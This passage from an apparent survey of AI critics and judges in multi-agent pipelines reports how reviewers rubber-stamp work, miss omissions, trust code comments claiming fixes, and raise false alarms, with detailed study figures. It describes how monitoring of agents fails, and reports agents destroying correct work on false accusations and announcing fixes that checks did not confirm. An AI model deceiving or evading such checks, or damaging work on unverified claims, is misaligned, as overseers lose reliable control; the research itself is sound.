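A warning counts as correct if the answer it rejects is wrong, whether or not the reviewer's reason is sound. The figures therefore don't distinguish an executor that ignores a bad argument against a wrong answer from one that ignores a good argument. Yang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the executor fails to take in the criticism or reads it and trusts its own reasoning more.

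A smaller test with another model is further evidence that high uptake doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because the changes agents make can be bad. The test used Google's Gemma 3 27B on 835 of the problems. Uptake was again far lower in the reviewer pipeline (9.2%) than in peer discussion (74.2%), and the reviewer was again more precise. But this time the pipeline had the higher final accuracy, at 65.6% compared with 58.7% for the discussion group, which also did worse than the single agent (60.5%).

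### New answers that are also wrong

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, concentrate on what happens after an agent departs from an answer it has received. They sort the possible responses into four regimes:

| Regime | Answer received | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Correct | Keeps it |
| Inherit-propagate | Wrong | Keeps it |
| Detect-correct | Wrong | Changes it to the correct answer |
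| Detect-miscorrect | Wrong | Changes it to another wrong answer |

The study tested five models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. In each run, either three agents debated for five rounds or one agent reviewed its own answer. The main analysis covers 14 cohorts, each a combination of a model, a question set and one of the two methods. In every cohort, more than half of the changed answers were wrong, from 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash debating graduate-level science questions to 94% for the small Llama 3.2 1B debating school arithmetic.

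The agents varied far more in how often they changed an answer. In debates on hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed its answer at 9.2% of opportunities and Gemini at 1.3%, although their initial accuracy was similar. Nilayam and colleagues conclude from these two patterns that adding agents or rounds can't be expected to improve accuracy if it only produces more changes and most changes are wrong.

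For the 53% to 94% range, Nilayam and colleagues count any changed answer as a detection, including one that changed because of a calculation slip or a formatting difference. No critic pointed to a specific mistake in these runs. The rate also includes changes from a correct answer, which the researchers put at under 2% of the total.

Their own results suggest that this share was much higher in at least one cohort. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to the science questions, it changed 126 of them, and 43 of the new answers were right. Accuracy fell by 2 points, whereas it would have risen by about 7 if almost all the changes had started from wrong answers. Roughly 55 of the changes must therefore have replaced a right answer, or slightly fewer if unreadable answers caused part of the fall. Among answers that were initially wrong, the miscorrection rate in this cohort would be about 40%, not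 the published 66%. It is therefore safer to read the range as the share of changed answers that ended up wrong than as the share of attempted corrections that failed.

Most of the models were also older and lacked extended reasoning, and Nilayam and colleagues switched off Gemini's thinking mode. Some debates still helped. GPT-4.1 gained 8.5 points on competition mathematics, mostly in the first exchange, and Nilayam and colleagues think the gain may come from majority voting.

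### Telling a model only that it is wrong

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) studies repair more cleanly by making detection perfect. It uses an oracle, a source of feedback that is always right. In each of 709 multiple-choice questions, a model chose which of four explanations best accounts for a given answer to a mathematics problem. The oracle then told the model whether its choice was correct, without revealing the right one, and the model answered again.

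A model that rules out its first choice and picks at random from the other three would be right a third of the time. Two of the five models did much worse than that:

| Model | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Random choice from the other three | 33.3% |

Even with a critic that never missed an error or raised a false alarm, the best model failed to correct almost 59% of its mistakes. The recovery rate measures uptake and repair together, so it counts a failure whether the model repeats its rejected answer or picks a new wrong one. Tao and colleagues suggest that a bare signal is often too weak to make a model abandon a wrong answer it is confident in.

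The oracle still improved overall accuracy by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 for GPT-4o, compared with asking the models to reconsider on their own. Much of the benefit came from questions the models had already got right. When the oracle confirmed those answers, the models kept 97% to 99.9% of them. Tao and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, but only without the oracle, and reconsidering slightly lowered both models' scores. It is still unknown how well newer models recover when an oracle rejects their answer.

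Real critics usually give a reason, and specific feedback helps models fix errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how well models revise flawed responses with and without user feedback. On naturally occurring examples, feedback raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The small model gained more but still left almost half of the problems unresolved.

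It is unclear why models don't fully use feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) rules out several possible causes, including the model's confidence, its familiarity with the material and the complexity of the reasoning. Changing how the model samples its answers improved results only modestly.

### Repair in longer tasks

Agents that can run programs have better evidence than agents that exchange opinions about mathematics. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. To find out whether an agent's first complete solution was right, they replayed its commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests. They compared the result with the agent's own checks.

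The agents checked their work almost every time. On average, they caught 61% of the wrong solutions, and 93% of their error reports were justified. They repaired 49% of the errors they caught, with individual agents ranging from 24% to 76%. At the average rates, an agent would fix about 30 of every 100 wrong solutions.

Each agent here checks its own work, so the failures can't come from one agent ignoring another, and better communication alone wouldn't remove them. Agents that repaired more errors also had much higher final accuracy (a correlation of 0.98), but part of this correlation is automatic, because every successful repair adds to the final score.

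Luo and colleagues also found a way to train this skill. They had a smaller model write a complete solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the smaller model on the stronger model's checks and repairs. This raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 46% to 63%. Training on solutions written entirely by the stronger model raised it only to 55%, perhaps because the smaller model then practised on solutions unlike its own.

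In longer tasks, an agent can react to a warning without correcting the mistake behind it. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed multi-agent runs. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of them, and there was some response in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of the responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form. The sample includes only failed runs, but it shows that a changed plan is poor evidence that the error has been fixed.

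### Commenting, rewriting and blocking

If an agent can only comment, an error gets fixed only when that agent spots it, another agent accepts the criticism, and the repair is correct. An inspector that rewrites messages doesn't need another agent to accept its correction, because the pipeline passes on the rewritten version. An inspector that blocks messages only has to spot the error, but blocking leaves the pipeline without an answer.

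The invented critic from the start of this section shows the difference. It catches 90 of 100 wrong answers, the solver acts on 40% of its comments, and half of all new answers are right, whoever writes them:

| Role | Answers fixed | Wrong answers carried forward | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 18 | 82 | 0 |
| Rewrites | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Blocks | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Rewriting fixes the most errors, provided the inspector is as good at the task as the solver. If only a fifth of its new answers were right, it would fix 18 errors, no more than the commenting critic. The inspector's mistakes also go straight into the pipeline, including any errors it adds to messages that were already correct. Blocking is best when a wrong answer would do more harm than a missing one.

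Critics can also both comment and block. In Park and colleagues' simulation system, they comment first and block only as a last resort. Yang and colleagues' pipeline submitted the bounded-sequence answer despite the reviewer's last objection. A rule like Park and colleagues' would have stopped that submission, but it wouldn't have produced the right answer.

When a check blocks an answer, some agent has to try again, and it can easily repeat the mistake. In a small test of 25 runs in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), all 21 alarms from a monitor of the agent's behaviour led to an attempted repair. Trying again fixed only one of the five types of fault, drifting away from the goal, and fixed it in four of five cases. Returning the agent to an earlier state often fails for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues judged that going back to just before the error would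 have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 of the others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have restarted with the same fault.

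## When does a critic become a rubber stamp?

Criticism can fix only the errors that a critic flags, and some critics flag almost none. Jia and colleagues created such a rubber stamp on purpose by telling a judge to trust another agent unconditionally. Critics can also approve faulty work without any such instruction. Some don't look at the work closely, and some accept a claim that it is fine. Others make the same mistake as the agent they are checking, or don't notice that something is missing.

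### A high approval rate can mean two things

Suppose two critics in different pipelines each approve 98 of 100 answers. In one pipeline, 2 answers are wrong, and the critic flags both. In the other, 30 are wrong, and the critic flags 2 of them. A tester can't tell the critics apart by approval rate, but could do so by planting 20 known errors in copies of correct answers. The good critic should flag most of them, while the rubber stamp, with a recall of 2 in 30, would flag only one or two.

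The tester also needs the critic's verdicts on the correct copies. A critic that rejects everything has a recall of 100%, and one that rejects half of all work at random has a recall of about 50%, though neither can tell good work from bad. A useful critic has a recall well above its false alarm rate, which is the share of correct copies it rejects.

Approvals from an automatic check can be misleading. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared automatic and human review of the same test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, the automatic check passed all 100 conversations, while the human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another, it caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found.

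In a set of 220 conversations, the language model judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the shopping cart or with confirming the order. But its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass/fail check didn't use the scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A better judge would not have changed which conversations passed, so a test with planted errors has to record the decision that the pipeline acts on as well as the critic's comments.

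### Reviewing without checking

Even when critics' verdicts count, they may do little checking. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, used two models that read both text and images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, as peer reviewers of papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers and left the evidence against each one in place, so a careful reader could find the error. The errors included numbers that contradicted the results, invalid statistical claims, overstated findings, reversed conclusions or trends, and figure descriptions that did not match the image.

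A review counted as detecting an error only if it identified both where the error was and what was wrong. The models detected 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% with a one-sentence instruction to cross-check the numbers, claims and figures.

| Model and input | Ordinary prompt | With verification instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
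| Pixtral-Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

Under the ordinary prompt, neither Pixtral nor Qwen ever caught a reversed trend. Pixtral caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, which a reader can often spot by reading a single sentence. It caught only 20% to 36% of the contradictory numbers, which require comparing two parts of the paper, and Qwen caught almost none. Neither model reliably checked visual errors against the figures, even though nine of the errors showed only in the image.

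Half of the reviews written from the text alone described figures the model had never received, which is the clearest sign that the models weren't checking the papers. The models' scores also barely depended on the papers. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones, while the two models, given only the text, scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Adding the figures raised the models' scores and lowered their detection rates.

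Both models are several generations old, and Pixtral also proposed the errors and judged which ones the reviews had detected. Alharbi checked 63 of its detection verdicts by hand and agreed with 92% of them. Newer models probably do better on these papers, but age doesn't fully explain the low rates, since GPT-5.4 also found few of the real errors in the test on published corrections described earlier. The audit counted only hits on planted errors, so it can't show whether the verification instruction also produced more false alarms.

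Changing how the reviewer reads may help more than telling it to be careful. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested a reviewer that keeps a running summary as it reads a paper. It caught 10 to 18 percentage points more of the planted errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a single-prompt reviewer did. Recall hardly changed (47.3% compared with 45.8%) for altered mathematical symbols, which a reviewer can often detect from the surrounding text alone.

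### Work that looks finished

A critic can also approve work because it looks complete. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recordings of people using desktop software. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the two recordings matches each instruction with a competent run of the wrong task. In one, the user designs, recolours and exports a logo without trouble, but the logo contains a pentagon instead of the triangle the instruction asked for.

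The judges either received the whole run at once or used tools to open the screenshots they wanted. These are results for the 528 hardest cases, with a rejected faulty run counted towards recall and a rejected valid run counted as a false alarm:

| Judge | Access to the run | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 90.0% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Whole run | 80.7% | 43.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools | 75.4% | 23.3% |
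| Qwen 3.6 27B | Tools | 65.4% | 24.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Whole run | 61.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Whole run | 43.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Tools | 31.9% | 38.3% |

Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B is the closest to a rubber stamp in the table, approving 95% of the valid runs but also 56% of the faulty ones. Gemma 4 31B rejected valid runs more often than faulty ones, so its verdicts were worse than guessing. Unusable replies, which Lù and colleagues counted as mistakes, may partly explain this.

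Gemma also opened an average of only one screenshot per run, the minimum the prompt asked for, although half of the runs had 121 steps or more. GPT-5.5 opened about 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30 but was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.5, so looking at more screenshots wasn't enough by itself.

Giving the judges tools had mixed results. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on valid and faulty runs, rose from 68.6% to 80.9%, the best result in the study. For Qwen 3.6 27B it fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. The judge's whole software set-up differed with and without tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing screenshots.

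Lù and colleagues also removed information to see what the verdicts depended on. Without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B approved 98.9% of the runs, right or wrong, because nothing in a faulty run looks like a failure. When it had the instruction but only the final screenshot, its balanced accuracy was 49.1%, about the same as guessing. A critic that looks only at the end result would miss many of these mistakes.

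Judges may also confirm that the requested result exists but overlook an extra action that does harm. In one run, the user finished a project-management task but posted the update to the wrong channel, which reached the whole organisation. Claude Opus 4.7 approved the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. The judges identified unwanted side effects less often than any other type of mistake. GPT-5.5 rejected the run and named the right type of mistake in 24% of these cases, compared with 78% of cases where the main task had failed.

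The 528 hard cases are ones that three other models often misjudged, so the rates are lower than they would be on typical work. On the easier cases, the best judges reached balanced accuracies of about 95%. The faulty runs also came from people carefully doing a slightly different task, so they don't include the loops and crashes that agents produce, some of which should be easier to notice.

### Taking a statement about the work for the work

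A critic that believes code comments or agents' reports on their own progress has less reason to check the work. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the agents found an error in a piece of code when it had no comment, but accepted the same faulty code when a comment said that the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six of their systems, and conclude that the models gave more weight to ordinary language than to code.

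Huang and colleagues' case study shows that the effect occurs in very different systems, but they don't report how often. They also didn't test whether hiding the comments from the critic would prevent it.

Instead of believing a report, one can check the thing it describes. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, did this for ten announced code fixes on a live platform with 19 agents. A coordinating account had told all the agents that each fix was in place and had passed its check. Lei and Lei used fixed rules to look for the relevant code in the file each announcement named, and four of the ten failed this test.

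None of the four failed checks proves that a fix was missing. In two cases, the code was in a different file. In the third, it was in a file with the right name but in a different directory. In the fourth, the code is in the named file, and Lei and Lei say they can't reproduce their own failing verdict. The 40% failure rate therefore shows at most that some announcements pointed to the wrong place and that a mechanical check can be wrong, so it shouldn't be read as a rate of false claims.

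Ten fixes are also a very small sample, and Lei and Lei, who operate the coordinating account, did the checks themselves. They searched the code without running it, so the six fixes that passed may still not work. Finding the right code in the right file is stronger evidence than an announcement of a fix, but weaker than a test that triggers the original bug.

### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

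A critic may examine an answer closely and approve it because it would have given the same answer. *Knowing When to Critique* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaCrit, a system of four agents. One drafts an answer, a monitoring agent questions whether it is valid, and a control agent criticises the reasoning. The last agent writes the final answer from everything the others produced.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo as its backbone, MetaCrit got 94% of 817 questions right on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Hou and colleagues sorted the 48 errors by cause:

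- In 27, the agents agreed on the same plausible but wrong answer, so the last agent had nothing to prompt a challenge.
- In 13, the backbone model didn't know the relevant fact. For example, all four agents named Phoenix as the largest US city that isn't on navigable water, but the reference answer is Indianapolis.
- In 8, an agent raised a relevant point and the last agent still chose the wrong answer.

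An agent may have raised a doubt in some of the 27 cases. In the published example, the question is where fortune cookies come from, and the reference answer is that their origin is unclear. The monitoring agent said the origin is disputed, but the drafting and control agents favoured the United States, and the final answer followed them.

These errors also remained after the critics' review. Accuracy fell to 75% without the monitoring agent and to 77% without the control agent. Critics that share a backbone with the solver can therefore catch many of its mistakes, but the mistakes they miss are the ones they share with it.

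Silence from such critics is weak evidence that an answer is right. In a group of 204 questions, neither critic objected to 57 of the answers, but only 74% of those were correct, so about 15 wrong answers passed. When only the monitoring agent objected, accuracy was 64%. Accuracy was about 80% across the whole group, compared with 94% on the full test, so these rates are useful mainly for comparison with one another.

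Using a different model for the critic reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't remove it. *Pramana* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, and more often if they came from the same family. A different model may also be too weak to help. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a weak reviewer doubled token use without changing any of 100 final answers.

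Shared errors are also a problem for tests with planted errors. A tester usually plants a mistake in an answer that the backbone model can get right, so a critic on the same backbone has the knowledge to catch it. The critic can have high recall in the test and still approve the mistakes its own model makes. Testers can reduce this problem by including wrong answers the backbone model has previously given.

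### Faults that leave nothing to point at

A missing sentence is harder for a critic to catch than a false one, because the critic has to work out what necessary information should have been there. *AbsenceBench* (2025) showed that models struggle to identify missing text even when they have the original next to the shortened version, although a simple comparison program could find the gap.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found the same weakness when models reviewed answer keys, the lists of answers that a test accepts. The models were six to seven times as likely to detect a wrong entry that the researchers had added as to notice that a correct one had been removed. After subtracting the flags that would have occurred on faultless lists too, the detection rates were 30% for added entries and 9% for missing ones, and the uncertainty range for the 9% includes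 zero.

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where AI scribes write clinical notes from recorded consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted one error in each of several hundred notes and gave judges both the note and the transcript. Some errors removed a fact established in the consultation, such as a drug allergy, while others added or changed one.

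Fox and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts on the faulty and correct versions of each note to see whether they could detect a difference at all. With ties counted as half, the eight judge designs rated the faulty version lower in 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or changed content, but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with omissions. Guessing would give 50%. A test that plants only additions and changes would therefore make these judges look like good critics, although they miss most omissions.

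Doctors may not have the same weakness. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is only rough.

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy that left the basic task unchanged. They told the judges to check completeness as well as accuracy, replaced yes-or-no verdicts with scores, asked eight times instead of once, reworded the prompt, and had an automatic optimiser rewrite it. None made the judges usable on single notes. Some remedies led the judges to flag more notes, but most of those also increased the flags on complete notes.

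What did help was turning the search for gaps into a series of ordinary checks. The judge first lists the facts established in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tested this procedure both as a series of separate steps and as a single prompt:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% |
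| Score for accuracy and completeness, eight votes | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List of facts, checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List of facts, checked within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes-or-no judge has the highest detection rate in the table but also flags almost a third of the complete notes. The single prompt detects nearly as many omissions with about a fifth as many false alarms. The separate steps cost about ten times as much per note as the single prompt, but they also name the missing fact and its severity.

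Some of the single prompt's gain may come from extra computation, because it worked only when the model had room to reason, while the ordinary judges ran without extended reasoning. Fox and colleagues also chose the flagging rules for the two successful methods after seeing results, so the rates could be lower on new notes.

Even the better method missed 63% of the notes with an omission. Both methods failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. In one example, the examination section no longer recorded an important finding, but the doctor's conclusion still referred to it. A check for whether the fact appears anywhere in the note can pass even though the examination record is incomplete.

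## When do false alarms cost more than the errors caught?

A critic does more harm than good when the correct answers it makes wrong outnumber the wrong answers it fixes. The risk is greatest in a pipeline that already works well, because most of its answers are correct and few need fixing.

### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measure this balance by running the same tasks twice, once with an agent alone and once with a critic that can interrupt it. Each task then falls into one of four groups:

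| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails alone** | No change | Recovery |
| **Succeeds alone** | Disruption | No change |

Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of those failures that become successes with it, and d the share of successes that become failures. Recoveries then make up p·r of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − p)·d, so

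change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

The critic helps only if p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d. Adding p·d to both sides gives p·(r + d) > d, which means that the failure rate has to exceed a threshold:

p > d / (r + d).

The threshold is 50% if the critic is as likely to break a successful run as to fix a failed one, and 80% if it is four times as likely to break a successful run.

Both rates depend on the other agents as well as the critic. The recovery rate r, the share of wrong answers that criticism fixes, is roughly recall × uptake × repair. The disruption rate d is roughly the false alarm rate multiplied by the share of false alarms that lead the pipeline to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A solver that ignores most criticism therefore keeps both d and r low.

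### The same rates on hard and easy tasks

Vasudev and colleagues work through an example from ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands. The agent, which ran on the small model Qwen-3-8B, failed 89% of the tasks alone. With the critic, it recovered 12% of its failures and lost 56% of its successes. The threshold is 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%, so a failure rate of 89% is just high enough for the critic to help:

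0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045.

That is a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In 1,000 tasks, the critic would rescue about 107 and spoil about 62.

As an illustration, suppose the same recovery and disruption rates applied to an agent that fails only 40% of its tasks:

0.40 × 0.12 − 0.60 × 0.56 = 0.048 − 0.336 = −0.288.

The success rate would fall by about 29 points, with 48 tasks rescued and 336 spoiled in every 1,000.

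No experiment produced this second result, and a real loss would probably be smaller. An agent that succeeds at one task in nine often succeeds partly by luck, so it may fail the same task on a second attempt even without a critic. The 56% includes the effect of that luck. Successes on easier tasks are usually more repeatable. In one run of 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several documents, the same agent failed 42 without the critic. With the critic, it recovered 7 of those and lost 11 of its 58 successes. The recovery rate was 17%, the disruption rate 19% and the threshold 53%, so the critic lowered the success rate by 4 points.

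### An accurate critic that lowered scores

The critic in these tests is a small model that Vasudev and colleagues trained to predict, at each step, whether the agent's run will fail. On tasks it had not seen in training, its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.94. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a higher failure score to a random example from a failed run than to a random example from a successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure doesn't depend on the score that triggers an alarm or on what the agent does next.

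In the main tests, the critic raised an alarm when it estimated the chance of failure at over 60%, up to three times per task. The software then either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. Vasudev and colleagues tested each response with the critic's raw scores and with scores adjusted for overconfidence. They ran these four versions with three agents on HotPotQA, ALFWorld and GAIA, a set of questions that often require web searches and other tools.

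| Tasks and agent | Success without critic | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
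| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Even the best versions ranged from a gain of 2.8 points to a loss of 30. No version beat the agent alone on either set of questions. Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA questions alone and still did worse with the critic, so a high failure rate wasn't enough to make the critic useful.

The HotPotQA run described above shows that a critic with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For Qwen, the critic's AUROC was 0.98, but it interrupted the agent at least three times in 78 of the 100 tasks. Working alone, the agent had failed only 42 of the 100, so the critic must have interrupted it in at least 36 of the 58 tasks it could do without help. Some of the later alarms may have been justified, because an agent can go wrong after a false first alarm.

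All the disruptions that Vasudev and colleagues examined occurred on tasks that the agent solved in its first step or two when working alone. One question was which Cantonese slang term can mean "ghost man" and also refer to Westerners. Alone, the agent immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo". After three alarms, it gave Chinese characters instead of the English term. MiniMax often gave no answer because it used up its allowed steps on new attempts. The share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

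Changing the alarm threshold didn't solve the problem. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds between 40% and 90% with Qwen on HotPotQA, and the best still scored 3 points below the agent alone. At the standard threshold, the critic did only slightly better than raising the same number of alarms at random (51% compared with 49%). A critic with 14 billion parameters had a slightly lower AUROC than one with 0.6 billion, which Vasudev and colleagues attribute to a lack of varied training data.

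They also calculated that a perfect critic, interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail, would improve the three agents' scores on HotPotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better answer would improve them by 6.7 to 11.0 points. Reaching those gains would require a perfect judge, but choosing between finished answers avoids disrupting a run that is going well.

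These results are strong evidence that developers can't decide whether to use a critic from its AUROC alone. They are weaker evidence about critics that explain their objections, because the critic tested here only predicts failure. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written for the task, Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without the critic, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. But the agent's own model wrote the explanations, without knowing whether anything was wrong.

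One table in the paper also conflicts with the main results. It lists more recoveries than disruptions on the question sets for Qwen (66 versus 31) and GLM (58 versus 13), which would mean the critic helped both models. The losses above are safer to rely on because they come from success rates that the paper also gives run by run.

### Trying a critic on 50 tasks first

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic, and using the critic only if the failure rate is comfortably above the threshold. The rates in the ALFWorld example come from a 50-task pilot of this kind. The pilot predicted a gain, and the full test of 202 tasks confirmed a smaller one. Undoing the agent's actions added 4.7 points in the pilot and 2.1 in the full test. The best version in the full test added a warning and gained 2.8 points. That result is statistically significant, but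 Vasudev and colleagues treat it as evidence of the effect's direction, not a precise estimate of its size.

The formula necessarily matches the results of the runs that supplied its rates, because it only adds up their outcomes. The pilot matters because it tests whether those rates hold for other tasks of the same kind. Vasudev and colleagues haven't tested whether rates from one kind of task apply to another, but they think they probably don't.

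A small pilot also works badly for a reliable pipeline. If the pipeline fails one task in 20, a pilot of 50 tasks will contain only two or three failures, too few to estimate the recovery rate. Planted errors can supply more failures, but the estimated recovery rate will be too high if they are easier to catch than natural ones. The disruption rate still has to be measured on clean runs.

### How often does an agent have to be faulty?

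A similar calculation shows how common faulty agents have to be before a role pays for itself. When Huang and colleagues added only the Challenger to Self-collaboration, the score rose by 27.4 points if AutoTransform had made the coder faulty and fell by 1.6 points if no agent was faulty. If q is the share of runs with a faulty agent, the gains and losses balance when

q × 27.4 = (1 − q) × 1.6,

which gives q = 1.6 / (27.4 + 1.6) = 5.5%. If a fifth of runs had a faulty agent, the Challenger would raise the average score by about 4.2 points. If only one run in 100 did, it would lower the average by about 1.3 points.

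The 5.5% is calculated from Huang and colleagues' table, not a result they report, and it depends heavily on the small loss in clean runs. That loss of 1.6 points is fewer than three of the 164 problems, so it could easily be chance. If there is no real loss, the Challenger is worth having however rare faulty agents are, apart from its running costs. If the real loss is three times the measured one, the Challenger breaks even only when 15% of runs have a faulty agent.

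The other results give little sign of a loss. Self-collaboration's clean score was 76.8 with both the Challenger and the Inspector, slightly higher than without them, so the two roles together have no break-even point. The Challenger didn't change Camel's clean score. False alarms therefore don't seem to be a serious problem for these roles on short coding tasks.

The break-even point also applies only to agents as faulty as the one in the test. An agent that errs only occasionally does less damage, so correcting it gains less. If the gain were 5 points instead of 27.4, and the true loss in clean runs were 1.6 points, the Challenger would break even only when 24% of runs had such an agent.

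### Catching more omissions by flagging more of everything

Developers can often make a critic catch more errors by making it more suspicious, but it then flags more correct work too. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured this trade-off with models that read both text and images. Each model saw a picture of a social situation, a judgement of whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the judgement. In some cases the researchers had removed an important step from the reasoning. They compared three prompts for finding the gap. The last two columns below apply their rates to 100 pieces of reasoning, 10 of which have a step missing:

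| Prompt | Recall on omissions | False alarm rate | Omissions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% | 3.1 | 18 |
| Prompt that sets out the types of error | 79% | 20% | 7.9 | 18 |
| Prompt aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 9.0 | 45 |

Setting out the types of error raised recall by 48 points without adding false alarms. Aiming the prompt at omissions raised recall by only another 11 points, and it raised the false alarm rate by 30 points. In the example, the prompt aimed at omissions catches about one more omission but raises 27 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if a missed omission does about 25 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true of a drug allergy missing from a clinical note, if a false alarm only means that a doctor reads the note again. It is much less likely when every alarm makes an agent rewrite its work.

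If a missed omission and a false alarm are equally bad, the more suspicious prompt is better only when more than 73% of the reasoning has a step missing.

The 79% may also be hard to reproduce. In a separate test, a model checked the same 50 omissions five times each and identified them in only 28% of attempts, though it identified contradictions every time. People also found omissions hard to spot. In a study of 800 participants who each judged one piece of reasoning, 39% of those who saw an omission reported an error, compared with 16% of those who saw sound reasoning.

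### How agents respond to false accusations

The damage from a false alarm depends on whether the accused agent gives in. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* with CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks in areas such as coding, file management and banking. Every scored run starts from work known to be correct. A message or document then wrongly blames that work for a problem, without telling the agent what to change. The agent can find evidence supporting the work, but the facts that would settle the matter are in a system it can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

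Mao and colleagues measured the damage by running a fixed series of later events on the state the agent left. In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a website's security certificate setting for an error. The test then makes 60 secure connections to the site. All of them succeed if the agent kept the setting, and all fail if it removed it. GPT-5.6-Sol identified that there was no replacement certificate but still removed the setting.

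The 14 models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. The share of runs in which they damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. It was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol. In more than half of the runs in which Claude Opus 5 did damage, it had first cited evidence that the work was correct.

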